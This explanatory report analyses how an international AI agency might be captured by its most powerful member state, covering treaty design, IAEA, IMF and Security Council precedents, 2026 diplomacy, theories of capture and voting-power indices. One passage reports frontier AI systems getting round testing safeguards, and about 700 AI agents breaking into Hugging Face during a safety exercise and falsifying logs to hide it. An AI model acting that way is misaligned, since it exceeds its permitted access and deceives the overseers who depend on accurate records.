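# Capture of an international AI agency by its most powerful member state

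## What an international AI agency would be and who wants one

An international AI agency is a body that states would create to set rules for advanced AI, check whether governments and companies follow them, or share the technology's benefits among countries. No such body with inspection powers exists yet. In September 2026, leaders of twenty states and the European Commission asked UN members to explore founding one. The UN Secretary-General backed them, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has also called for one. The United States government rejects the idea.

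Much of the difficulty with an international AI agency is that it needs the cooperation of its strongest member, the one with the most money, the best technology and the least to lose by leaving. That member is often the United States, but an agency led by China would have the same problem. Capture usually means that one member gains a lasting ability to make the agency serve that member's interests, against the agency's mandate and the wishes of most other members.

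### How an international organisation is built

Every international organisation starts from a treaty, sometimes called a charter, statute or articles of agreement. Governments negotiate the text, and each state joins by ratifying it under its own law. The treaty sets the organisation's mandate (what it is for and what it may do), its organs, its voting rules and the procedure for amendment. A state that never ratifies has no obligations to the organisation, and many treaties let a member leave after giving notice. A state can therefore bargain by threatening to stay out before the founding or to leave afterwards.

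All members meet in a plenary body, where each normally has one vote. The plenary, which in many organisations meets once a year, approves the budget, admits new members and elects some or all of the board, a smaller group of member states. The board takes most decisions between those meetings, because nearly two hundred delegations cannot run an organisation from week to week. On some boards, every seat rotates and every vote counts the same. On others, a few states sit permanently, cast more votes than the rest, or hold a veto, which lets one member block a decision.

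The secretariat is the agency's permanent staff, led by a director general or equivalent. Its officials draft the papers on which the board votes, carry out inspections and write up the findings. Formally, they answer only to the organisation and may not take instructions from their home governments, but they depend on money from those governments. Some of it comes as assessed contributions, the shares of the regular budget that members are legally required to pay. The rest comes as voluntary contributions, which are called earmarked when the giver restricts them to a purpose it has chosen. One member also hosts the agency under a headquarters agreement that covers premises, visas and the legal immunities of staff.

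Suppose a treaty forbids anyone to train an AI model above a certain size without prior safety tests, and one government suspects a company in another country of doing so and passes what it knows to the agency's secretariat. Inspectors ask the company's government for access to the data centre. The director general decides how hard to press and what to put in the report. The board then reads the report and votes on whether the company broke the rule and what should follow. A powerful member can influence any stage of this process. It may have supplied the tip, paid for the inspectors' equipment, or lobbied for the appointment of the official who wrote the report, and it may hold enough votes to block a board decision. Of these forms of influence, the treaty would show only the voting power.

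### Three precedents

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957, helps states use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under these checks, called safeguards, states declare their material, and inspectors count it, seal it and monitor it with cameras. When the agency's 35-member board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but not the five states it recognises as nuclear powers. Advocates of an AI agency cite the IAEA more than any other precedent, since it is the best-known standing inspectorate for a technology with both civilian and military uses.

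The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that cannot meet their foreign payments, and it attaches conditions to the loans. Delegates agreed its articles at Bretton Woods in 1944, and it is based in Washington. Each member pays in a quota that roughly reflects its weight in the world economy. Votes largely follow quotas, a system called weighted voting, and the United States has the largest share. An AI agency would not lend money, but it would face many discretionary decisions, such as which model to examine first or which poor country gets computing time. The IMF has made such decisions for decades, and scholars have compared the terms that different borrowers received.

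The UN Security Council is responsible for peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly, in which each UN member has one vote, elects ten others for two-year terms. A substantive resolution needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, which may include sanctions or the use of force. An AI agency that found a serious breach would probably have to turn to the Council, as the IAEA does, and would then need all five permanent members to consent or abstain.

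### What the agency would do

Proposals for an AI agency combine four jobs, with different emphasis on each. The least intrusive is setting standards for how developers should test models, guard them against theft and report accidents, in enough detail that regulators in different countries can apply them the same way. National governments then put the standards into their own law, and nobody has to admit foreign inspectors.

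Evaluation is more demanding because it requires privileged access to a model and people with the skill to test it. The agency's staff, or laboratories it accredits, examine the model itself to find out, for instance, whether it can break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon.

Verifying a limit means checking that a government or company keeps to a restriction it has accepted, such as a cap on the computing power used to train one model. Inspectors would want information about compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI systems, and they might want to visit the sites. Of the agency's possible jobs, this is the most similar to nuclear safeguards.

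The remaining job is to share the benefits of AI by giving countries without an AI industry access to models, compute and training, much as the IAEA supports nuclear medicine in its poorer members. Many developing states would presumably expect such help in return for accepting the agency's other jobs.

The strongest member matters more for some of these jobs than for others. A group of middle-sized powers could write standards by itself and test the models that companies sell in its markets, but it could not verify a limit on training inside a country that had refused to join.

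### Where things stood in late November 2026

The most prominent request for an agency came on 21 September 2026, when Alexander Stubb, President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Prime Minister of Norway, launched a joint appeal at UN headquarters in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatories, who cite recent cases in which frontier models, the most capable of their day, got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also urge UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

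Støre likened the proposed body to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The appeal itself does not go that far. To "enable" verification does not necessarily mean sending inspectors, and the signatories left open who would sit on a board, how votes would count, who would pay and where the staff would work. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the appeal is not binding, does not create an agency and does not specify the thresholds.

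The signatories come from Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and Türkiye, among others, with Kenya and South Africa from Africa and Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates from the Gulf. Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission. The Hindustan Times noted the absence of the United States, China, Britain and France. Russia is also missing, so none of the Security Council's five permanent members backed the appeal at its launch. No government from Latin America or South Asia did either. The list remains open to other leaders, but the first signatories mostly represent states that would be subject to an agency's rules but have little frontier AI of their own to inspect.

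António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the appeal on the day of the launch and used nearly the same wording to urge member states to explore the institution (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). His endorsement gives the idea standing at the UN but doesn't bring an agency much closer, because only governments can conclude the treaty and his term ends on 31 December 2026.

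Donald Trump responded the next day, telling the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Emmanuel Macron of France wanted every region to have computing power and be able to audit the models it uses. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil accused a handful of technology companies of bypassing the UN and its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group the General Assembly created in 2025.

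The United States has kept this position since. In the Security Council that same week, the American representative spoke against global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a Russian report. Two months later in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

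China has publicly taken the opposite position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that some major powers were trying to keep their technological superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a few days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson was asked whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI globally. The spokesperson replied that China wants the UN to be the main channel and will also talk to the United States. China also promotes its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

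The Trump administration does accept bilateral talks with China. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's summit with Trump in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet again by November and a bilateral channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

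Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in either country. In a recent case, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Triolo added that each government would first have to require its own companies to report such events, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

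Events in November more or less confirmed what he had said. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on the 10th that he wanted the two countries to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report republished as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

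The evidence for that agreement is thin. VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but does not mention the military. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, over Chinese objections. At a press conference on the 20th, Trump spoke of safeguards that the two countries could build together and also said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, confirmed that the two governments had set the next round of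 the dialogue for 27 November. The incident channel was still only planned when the leaders parted in Shenzhen.

The UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57 on 24 or 25 November (reports differ), over the objections of the United States and the European Union. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while the Russian reports give 42. The draft excludes military AI, affirms the UN's central role in discussions of AI governance, and supports the Scientific Panel and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), and the full Assembly votes in December. According to a Russian diplomat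 in CNews, Western delegations most resisted technology sharing and the passage against monopoly by a few companies and states.

The vote shows that governments may want a larger UN role and still disagree over whose text defines it. The European Union objected to the Russian version two months after the Commission's president signed an appeal for a new international institution. The vote does not measure support for an agency, because the draft would not create one.

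The governments that want an agency have little frontier AI to put under it, and the United States, which has the most, rejects the idea. If the United States changed its position, it could bring in the leading companies, most of the chips that matter, a large share of the money and many of the people able to test the models. An agency with those resources could do its work, but it would have reason to fear losing them. Having first refused to join, the United States could demand major concessions before doing so. As the member the agency could least risk offending, it would also have leverage in every later dispute over a report, an appointment or an inspection.

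## Deciding what counts as capture

An international agency is usually considered captured when one member has a lasting ability to steer it against both its mandate and the wishes of most other members. A strong member's leverage over reports and appointments is not enough by itself. Any competent AI agency would listen closely to the member with the best laboratories, and if that counted as capture, nearly every international organisation would be captured.

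The agency's mandate can conflict with the wishes of most members. For example, the strongest member might open all its data centres to inspectors, as the treaty requires, and bully a reluctant majority into doing the same. The others may resent the pressure, but the agency is doing its job. If instead most members quietly agree to ignore a duty they find expensive, the agency fails, but no single member has captured it.

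"Ability" is the more contestable word, because a state might be able to steer an agency and never do so. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are dominated when someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily. Rost (2026) applies that idea to AI governance in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, looking at whether the affected parties can in practice challenge, review and override decisions. The same test works for an agency's members. If the director general gave way to the strongest state, could the others see the file, force a debate and reverse the decision? If they could, that state has influence, perhaps a great deal, but has not captured the agency.

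### Influence, leadership, vetoes and companies

Influence covers any effect a member has on what the agency decides, including effects the rules are designed to produce. Leadership is a form of influence that the other members accept but could refuse. If American scientists devise a good test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and other members try it and vote to adopt it, the United States has led the agency without capturing it.

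A veto by itself lets a member block the agency's actions but not direct them. A member can veto a finding against itself, but it can't use that veto to make inspectors visit anyone else. A member that trades its veto, however, can steer the agency, for instance by letting the budget pass only if inspectors stay away from its companies.

The idea of capture comes from the study of companies. In a 1971 article, the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although later writers identify him with it. Fifty years later, a largely admiring reviewer in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, thought that he had overstated his case,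 above all in claiming that industries as a rule acquire their regulation.

An AI company could capture an agency against its own government's wishes, for example by lobbying the agency's staff to adopt laxer tests than the government wants. If the government itself demands lax tests because the company asked for them, this is capture by the state, even though the company benefits. The two cases need different remedies, since a ban on inspectors taking jobs in industry would do little to restrain a government that pays much of the agency's budget.

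### What a critic has to prove

The most careful account of the evidence needed to show capture comes from work on domestic regulators. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say that capture occurs when an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They allow that another kind of interest could take the industry's place, so the definition also covers a government. To show capture, a critic would have to give an account of the public interest that others could dispute and prove wrong, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that the interested party acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

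A regulator can benefit an industry by mistake, by coincidence or as a by-product of serving the public, so benefit alone is weak evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss think that critics diagnose capture far too often, and they give the use of an 1892 letter as an example. In it Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' federal regulator, because the railways could make use of it. Generations of writers have quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it contains only a prediction by a man with a stake in the matter, and no evidence of what the commission did. Similarly, a leaked memo in which a foreign ministry boasted that it could run the AI agency would not show whether it had done so.

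The public interest is hard to define, and Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that the statutes a legislature has passed could stand in for it. An international agency's charter can serve the same purpose. But powerful states also write charters, and an agency that faithfully carried out a lopsided one would not be captured in the sense used here. The flaw would be in the charter itself, and that should worry a government deciding whether to join at least as much as capture would.

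### How staff come to serve one member

Political scientists often describe an international organisation as an agent working for principals. In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues describe a principal as granting authority on conditions and being able to take it back, while the agent uses that authority on the principal's behalf. In an AI agency, the member states together are the principal and the secretariat is their agent. The members delegate to gain something, such as an inspectorate that each would struggle to run alone. In return they accept that the staff will sometimes do what they don't want, either by working less hard than they should (shirking) or by moving policy towards the staff's own preferences (slippage).

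Hawkins and colleagues distinguish discretion, the leeway that principals deliberately give an agent, from autonomy, the agent's remaining room for independent action once the principals have set up their controls. The UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for specific results. If a draft charter lets inspectors visit any data centre they choose, an assessor can therefore tell that they would have discretion, but not yet how much autonomy they would have.

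The usual concern in this literature is that an agency's staff will escape its members' control. Capture is the opposite problem, in which staff are too obedient to one member. A single member can rarely grant or withdraw an agency's authority alone, so under the strict definition it isn't the principal. It acts more like an outside party, which can try to influence the other members or bypass them and go directly to the staff. When it routinely bypasses them, it is in effect taking on a role that belongs to all the members together.

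The dominant state may get favorable decisions without asking for them. *A Political Economy of International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith 2021, preliminary draft) models a lending body whose staff have no liking for the dominant state. They only want as many projects approved as possible and dislike losing a vote. Each project has a value to the general membership and a separate political value to the dominant state. The staff judge strong projects without bias, but they also recommend, unasked, some middling ones that they would have rejected if the dominant state had not cared about them. The members tolerate some of this because they want the dominant state's money and the staff's expertise.

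The model assumes the staff's motives and uses the World Bank as its reference case, so it shows how deference could arise, not how often it does. It still exposes a gap in the standard of proof. Carpenter and Moss require intent and action by the interested party, but there would be no evidence of either if a director general dropped an inspection because he expected the strongest member to cut his budget. For an AI agency, lasting deference of this kind should count as capture, since the member can influence the agency even if it never makes a request.

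### Why weaker members put up with it

Randall Stone, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, has the best-known explanation of why other members tolerate such favours. His paper *Informal governance in international organizations* (2013) defines informal governance as unwritten rules and shared expectations that substantially modify or replace a treaty's terms. He distinguishes three kinds of power. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats, and it settles policy in ordinary times. Informal power is influence outside the normal channels, for example through lobbying the head of the organisation or shaping the agenda. Structural power comes from having attractive alternatives to the organisation whose use would hurt the other members.

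A state with structural power, meaning one that could do well outside the organisation, can't credibly promise to follow a rule that would severely damage its interests. A weaker state can, because it would lose more by breaking its word. Stone infers an exchange, which members rarely make explicit, in which weaker states get more formal control in ordinary times than their capabilities would earn them, and the strong state takes temporary control when its interests are strongly affected. In an AI agency, the strongest member might accept routine audits for years and then ask the director general to postpone one inspection because the data centre is running military work, and the other members would complain a little but allow it.

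The bargain lasts only if the strong state faces a moderate penalty for overriding the rules. Without a penalty, it would override them routinely and the weaker members would have little reason to stay. If the penalty were too large, the strong state might leave, which would make the agency less useful to everyone else. The penalty is usually bad publicity. Legal procedure increases it, because judges have to justify their rulings by legal reasoning and a party that tries to manipulate them looks illegitimate. Executive discretion reduces it, and choosing which data centre to inspect is an executive decision, so on Stone's account inspections would be among the easiest parts of an AI agency for the strong state to manipulate.

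*Controlling Institutions* (2011) describes the danger to an international institution of accommodating its most powerful member too little or too much. It argues that the United States marginalised the UN Security Council after the Council failed to support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq. The IMF, by contrast, leaned so far towards American preferences that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world.

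Other scholars dispute parts of the model, and statistical tests on IMF lending have not settled the matter. Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?*, argue that America's freedom to act outside the IMF limits its power inside, because other members often complain that it has not exhausted its own options before turning to the fund. Mareike Kleine, in the journal issue that Stone's article introduced, found that informal practice in European Union lawmaking helps governments in difficulty at home, and that state power plays little part. So if an agency bends its rules for small members in trouble as readily as for the strongest, the exceptions look like ordinary accommodation rather than capture.

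Stone's bargain blurs the line between influence and capture because the strong state always keeps the option of an override. It makes sense to draw the line where overrides stop being exceptional, or where the other members can no longer impose consequences on the strong state for using them. The other members' decision to stay doesn't prove that the agency hasn't been captured, because the strong state may be able to make them worse off outside it.

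Carpenter and Moss distinguish two degrees of capture. Regulation is weakly captured if the public is still better off with it than without it, and strongly captured if the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. A middle power could conclude that the AI agency is weakly captured and reasonably remain a member.

### Four signs

The broadest sign of capture is steering, in which the agency's programme comes to resemble one state's national strategy. For example, the agency might spend three years on securing models against theft, which matters most to the country with models worth stealing, while its promised help for countries without computing power never gets beyond a pilot project. A large member can win an argument over priorities fairly, so the assessor needs to know who drafted the order of work and whether the board ever debated it.

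Exemption, where one state or its friends escape an agency rule, is easier to document. Stone expects informal influence to appear as exceptions made for important countries when they urgently need them. The assessor can list every waiver, extension and postponed inspection and who received it, but the list will miss inspections that nobody dared to propose.

The strongest member can also use an agency against its rivals. Inspectors may visit them more often, interpret ambiguous evidence more harshly, or publish findings just before a trade negotiation. This is hard to judge, because a rival may deserve the attention. One check is whether the agency is as severe when it finds the same kind of gap in the records of the strongest member's allies.

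Leaks to one government differ from the other signs of capture because they can happen even when every formal decision is fair. Inspectors who measure a data centre learn how many chips it has, how it is cooled and perhaps what is being trained there, all of which a competing state would like to know. Minutes and voting records would not show a leak, so an assessor has to look at who can open the agency's files, whose computers store them and who employs the analysts.

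### The counterfactual test

One test for capture is whether the agency would have made the same decision, on the same facts, if an ordinary member had wanted it instead of the strongest one. Suppose the United States asks for three more months before evaluators examine an American model, and the agency agrees. If the agency would have given Kenya the same three months for the same reason, American power did not decide the matter.

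If the agency would have decided differently had its most powerful member wanted something else, that shows only that the member's power mattered. Under weighted voting, the founders intended it to matter. To establish capture, the assessor also has to show that the decision went against the agency's mandate and the wishes of most members, and that such decisions persist. Borderline decisions are the most informative. In the model by Malis and colleagues, staff treat an excellent project the same whichever state wants it, and the dominant state's wishes change the outcome only for doubtful projects.

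The main difficulty is that an agency may do what a powerful state wants simply because the two agree. Carpenter's *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) points out that an agency's decisions may match an industry's wishes because the industry is legitimately represented, or because its interests overlap with the public's. Copelovitch and Powers find the same problem at the IMF, where American interests are often close to those of the other large shareholders. If five powerful members all wanted a loan to go ahead, its approval is weak evidence of any one member's power.

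Very effective control would also look like agreement. Stone remarks that a state exploits structural power best when it never has to use it openly. If the agency has no record of quarrels with its strongest member, the two may share goals, or the agency may have submitted completely. To tell which, the assessor needs cases where the strongest member wanted something that most others did not, or where it changed its mind. If a new government in that country reverses its policy on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the agency's technical advice reverses a few months later without new evidence, it is hard to believe that the timing is a coincidence.

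### The same inspections for two reasons

Suppose an agency checks compliance with a cap on the computing power used to train a model. It has the budget for twelve inspections a year, and for two years it has used all of them on the strongest member's main rival.

In one hypothetical case, the agency scores every large data centre by a published method. Sites gain points for unexplained electricity use, missing chip records and refusals to install monitoring equipment. The strongest member's companies have declared their sites and let the agency monitor them remotely, while its rival's companies have not. The twelve highest-scoring sites all belong to the rival. This pleases the strongest member, but the agency would have sent its inspectors to that member's sites instead if the rival had been the more open of the two. On this evidence, the agency is doing its job. An assessor would still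 want to know whether the strongest member shaped the scoring method, and how the agency responded when one of that member's companies had a gap in its records.

In the other version there is no scoring. Each January the strongest member's intelligence service gives the agency a list of twelve suspicious sites, and inspectors visit them. Inspectorates call such material third-party information. The list may be entirely accurate, and the rival may be hiding just as much as in the first version. Someone who saw only the inspection records could not tell the two agencies apart.

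The counterfactual test can mislead an assessor who applies it carelessly. The staff may truthfully say that they would follow up a good list from any member. But no other member has the satellites and informants to compile one about the strongest state, so even under an even-handed rule, inspectors go only to other states every year. The assessor has to ask whether another member could have supplied such a list, as well as whether the agency would have acted on it. If no other member could, and the agency has neither its own means of finding suspicious sites in the strongest member's territory nor a board able to order inspections there, then the strongest member decides who faces inspection, and the agency is captured even if everyone on the list is guilty.

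## Reading the voting rules

The voting clause in an AI agency's charter is one of the few parts of the agency that an outsider can measure before it opens. The clause sets how many votes each member has and how many a proposal needs, so an assessor can work out who could pass or block a proposal. A member's power to do either is often quite different from its share of the vote.

### Counting swings

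In game theory, a coalition is any group of members that votes the same way. A coalition wins if its votes reach the threshold, and a member has a swing when it belongs to a winning coalition that would lose without it. A member's Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, is the number of swings it has across all winning coalitions divided by the total number of swings for all members.

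Suppose an AI agency has five members, A to E, with 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 votes, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. A wins with any partner, and the other four lose without A because they have only 50 votes together. There are 15 ways to choose one or more partners from those four, so there are 15 winning coalitions, and A is essential to all of them. Each of the others is essential only when it is A's sole partner, since A could win without it in any larger coalition. If each case in which a member is essential counts as one swing, there are 19 swings. A has 15 of them, which gives it about 79% of the power with 50% of the votes.

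If the threshold rises to 85, a coalition can spare only 15 votes, and just five coalitions win.

| Member | Votes | Swings at 51 | Share of power | Swings at 85 | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 15 | 79% | 5 | 33% |
| B | 20 | 1 | 5% | 5 | 33% |
| C | 15 | 1 | 5% | 3 | 20% |
| D | 10 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 7% |
| E | 5 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 7% |

When a decision needs 51 votes, B's 20 votes give it no more power than E's five, because A needs only one partner and can choose whichever member asks for least. When a decision needs 85 votes, A and B have equal power, because each can block it.

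The sociologist James Coleman proposed separating two abilities that the Banzhaf index combines. The power to prevent action is the share of winning coalitions that a member could make lose by leaving. The power to initiate action is the share of losing coalitions, including the case where nobody votes in favour, that a member could make win by joining. A's power to prevent action is 100% at both thresholds. When the threshold rises, A's power to initiate action falls from 88% (15 of 17 losing coalitions) to 19% (5 of 27), and B's power to prevent action rises from 7% to 100%.

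The higher threshold did not help A, which could already block every proposal. It took away most of A's ability to get its own way and gave B a veto. In general, a high threshold makes proposals easier to block and harder to pass. Since capture means steering an agency's decisions, an agency that needs 85% for everything is hard to capture through votes alone, but easy to paralyse.

Small changes in drafting can have large effects. If A gives one vote to D, the other four have 51 votes and can win without A. A then loses its veto, and its share of the swings drops to 64%. If A instead takes one vote from E, it wins alone and the others' votes never matter. An agency that gave votes in proportion to compute might well start with the United States holding a majority by itself.

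A charter can also require a double majority for major decisions, meaning most of the votes and most of the member states. Civil society groups have long demanded this for the IMF, according to Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020). If the toy agency requires 51 votes and the support of three of its five members, A needs two partners instead of one. It keeps its veto, but its share of the swings falls from 79% to 48%, slightly below its share of the votes. Middle powers negotiating with a dominant member would probably gain more from this rule than from a few extra votes each.

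The other common measure is the Shapley-Shubik index. It is calculated by having the members join a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. A member's score is the share of those orders in which its arrival makes the coalition win. In the toy agency, A scores 80% at the lower threshold and 38% at the higher one, close to the Banzhaf figures. The two indices differ much more for the UN Security Council.

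### The IMF: a veto over the constitution

IMF members share a pool of basic votes equally, and each also gets one vote for every 100,000 SDR of its quota (the SDR is the fund's reserve asset, valued against a basket of five currencies). The founders gave every member 250 basic votes as a concession to the equality of states. Because quotas grew while that number stayed the same, basic votes fell from over 14% of the total in 1956 to 2.1% in 1999. The IMF has since fixed the pool at 5.502% of all votes. If an AI agency's charter promises small states a number of votes rather than a percentage, their share could shrink in the same way.

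The IMF's quota formula weights GDP at 50%, openness at 30%, economic variability at 15% and reserves at 5%. An AI agency with weighted voting would also need a formula, and the choice between compute, GDP and population could matter more than anything else in the voting clause.

The United States has 16.49% of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress. Most everyday decisions, including the approval of individual loan programmes, need 50%. Major ones need 85%, and because 16.49% of the votes is more than the 15% that such a majority can spare, the United States can block them alone. A table of special majorities for financial decisions by the IMF (2016) shows what the 85% rule covers:

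- changes in members' quotas, and with them the distribution of votes;
- allocations of SDRs, the principle for valuing them, and the choice of official bodies that may hold them;
- sales of gold, and its acceptance in payment;
- changes in the periods within which borrowers must repay, and in what counts towards a member's reserve position;
- balance-of-payments help to developing members from one special account;
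- expelling a member;
- amending the articles of agreement, which also takes three-fifths of the members.

A second tier of decisions needs 70% of the vote. It includes setting interest rates on the fund's lending, postponing repayments and suspending a member's voting rights. The United States cannot block these decisions alone and would need partners with about another 13.5%.

The American veto therefore covers changes to the fund's constitution and balance sheet, but not loans. If American wishes affect who gets a loan and on what terms, as many scholars suspect, the 85% rule can't be the direct cause. Someone reading an AI charter should note the voting threshold for each kind of decision, because a state that can veto amendments and budgets may not be able to veto the inspection of a data centre.

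In *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, Dennis Leech (2002) calculated Banzhaf and Coleman indices for the fund using the votes of 1999, when the United States had 17.55%. In the Board of Governors, on which all 178 members then sat, America's share of the swings was 25.4% at a 50% threshold but only 3.6% at 85%. Japan, with 6.3% of the votes, had almost the same share as America at 85%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 85% increased America's power to prevent action from 76% to 100%, but reduced its power to initiate action from 76% to about one in 80,000.

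Leech also calculated what percentage of the votes the United States would need for its power to match its 17.55% share. It would need only 14% for ordinary decisions but almost 70% for decisions that require an 85% majority, because the high threshold makes members' power nearly equal.

He concluded that the United States would have more influence if the fund took every decision by simple majority. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation at Bretton Woods, had made a similar argument in 1943, when the American plan required four-fifths of the votes for major decisions. Keynes warned that gold-producing countries might use the rule to stop the United States from changing the dollar's value in gold. He also warned that the rule would limit America's ability to make changes as much as it protected America from changes it didn't want.

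The American negotiators preferred the veto anyway, and a dominant state has good reason to. Leech's calculation gives equal weight to losing a chance to pass something and losing a chance to stop something. But a state with what Stone calls structural power can often pursue its aims outside the organisation, so it may care much more about preventing the organisation from acting against it. The strongest member of an AI agency would probably have the same preference, because it would have plenty of ways to influence AI development on its own and would mainly fear a binding decision against its companies.

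The members also raised the threshold from 80% to 85% in 1969 so that the United States could pay in a smaller share and still keep its veto. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), the United States has chosen to let its share fall to make room for new members and reduce its commitments, while protecting the veto. A threshold can therefore matter more to a dominant state than its number of votes, so it is important whether a charter lets members change thresholds later.

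China has a comparable position in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded. It has 26.4% of the votes there, and the bank's articles require three-quarters of all votes for the most important decisions. In both institutions, the leading state has slightly more votes than it needs to block such decisions.

Groups of members can also have a veto. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together had 14.8% of quotas according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), just too little to block a decision that needs 85%. Adding Saudi Arabia's 2.1% would have been enough. Their voting shares are slightly lower than their quota shares, but the result is the same. Such a group would have to agree on every vote, whereas the United States can block a decision alone. The quota increase that governors approved in 2023 also needs the consent of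 members with 85% of quotas, and in May 2026 the IMF extended the deadline to 15 November (*Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026).

### The Security Council: five vetoes

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto. In the Shapley-Shubik calculation, an elected member therefore decides the outcome only if it joins ninth, after all five permanent members and three other elected members. That happens in about 0.19% of the possible orders, so each elected member has an index of 0.0019. The five permanent members split the rest equally, at about 0.196 each, and together hold 98% of the power.

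The Banzhaf index gives a less extreme result. There are 848 winning coalitions, each containing the five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. Each permanent member is essential to all 848, and each elected member to 84. If each case in which a member is essential counts as a swing, each permanent member has 16.7% of the swings, or 83% for the five together, and each elected member has 1.7%. A permanent member is therefore about ten times as powerful as an elected one by this index, compared with about a hundred times by the other measure.

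Leech concedes that the two indices have often given different results and that the literature offers little help in choosing between them. He prefers Banzhaf, partly because it fitted independent evidence about the influence of large shareholders in companies, while Shapley-Shubik did not. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who wrote a standard book on the subject, think that Shapley-Shubik suits votes on how to divide a prize and that a version of Banzhaf suits votes on decisions that affect everyone. In an AI agency, adopting a safety standard would affect everyone, while allocating subsidised computing time is closer to dividing a prize. Anyone who quotes a single figure for a state's voting power should at least name the index used.

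By all the indices, a permanent member has far more power to block resolutions than to get them passed. It can defeat any resolution, but its vote turns only 2.7% of losing coalitions into winning ones. Even if an AI agency's own board had no vetoes, any one of the five permanent members could stop the Council from enforcing the agency's findings.

The calculation assumes that everyone votes yes or no, so it ignores abstention, which lets a permanent member tolerate a decision without endorsing it. At the IMF, abstaining on a decision that requires 85% has the same effect as voting against it, because the threshold is a share of all votes, not just those cast. An AI agency's charter should state which rule applies.

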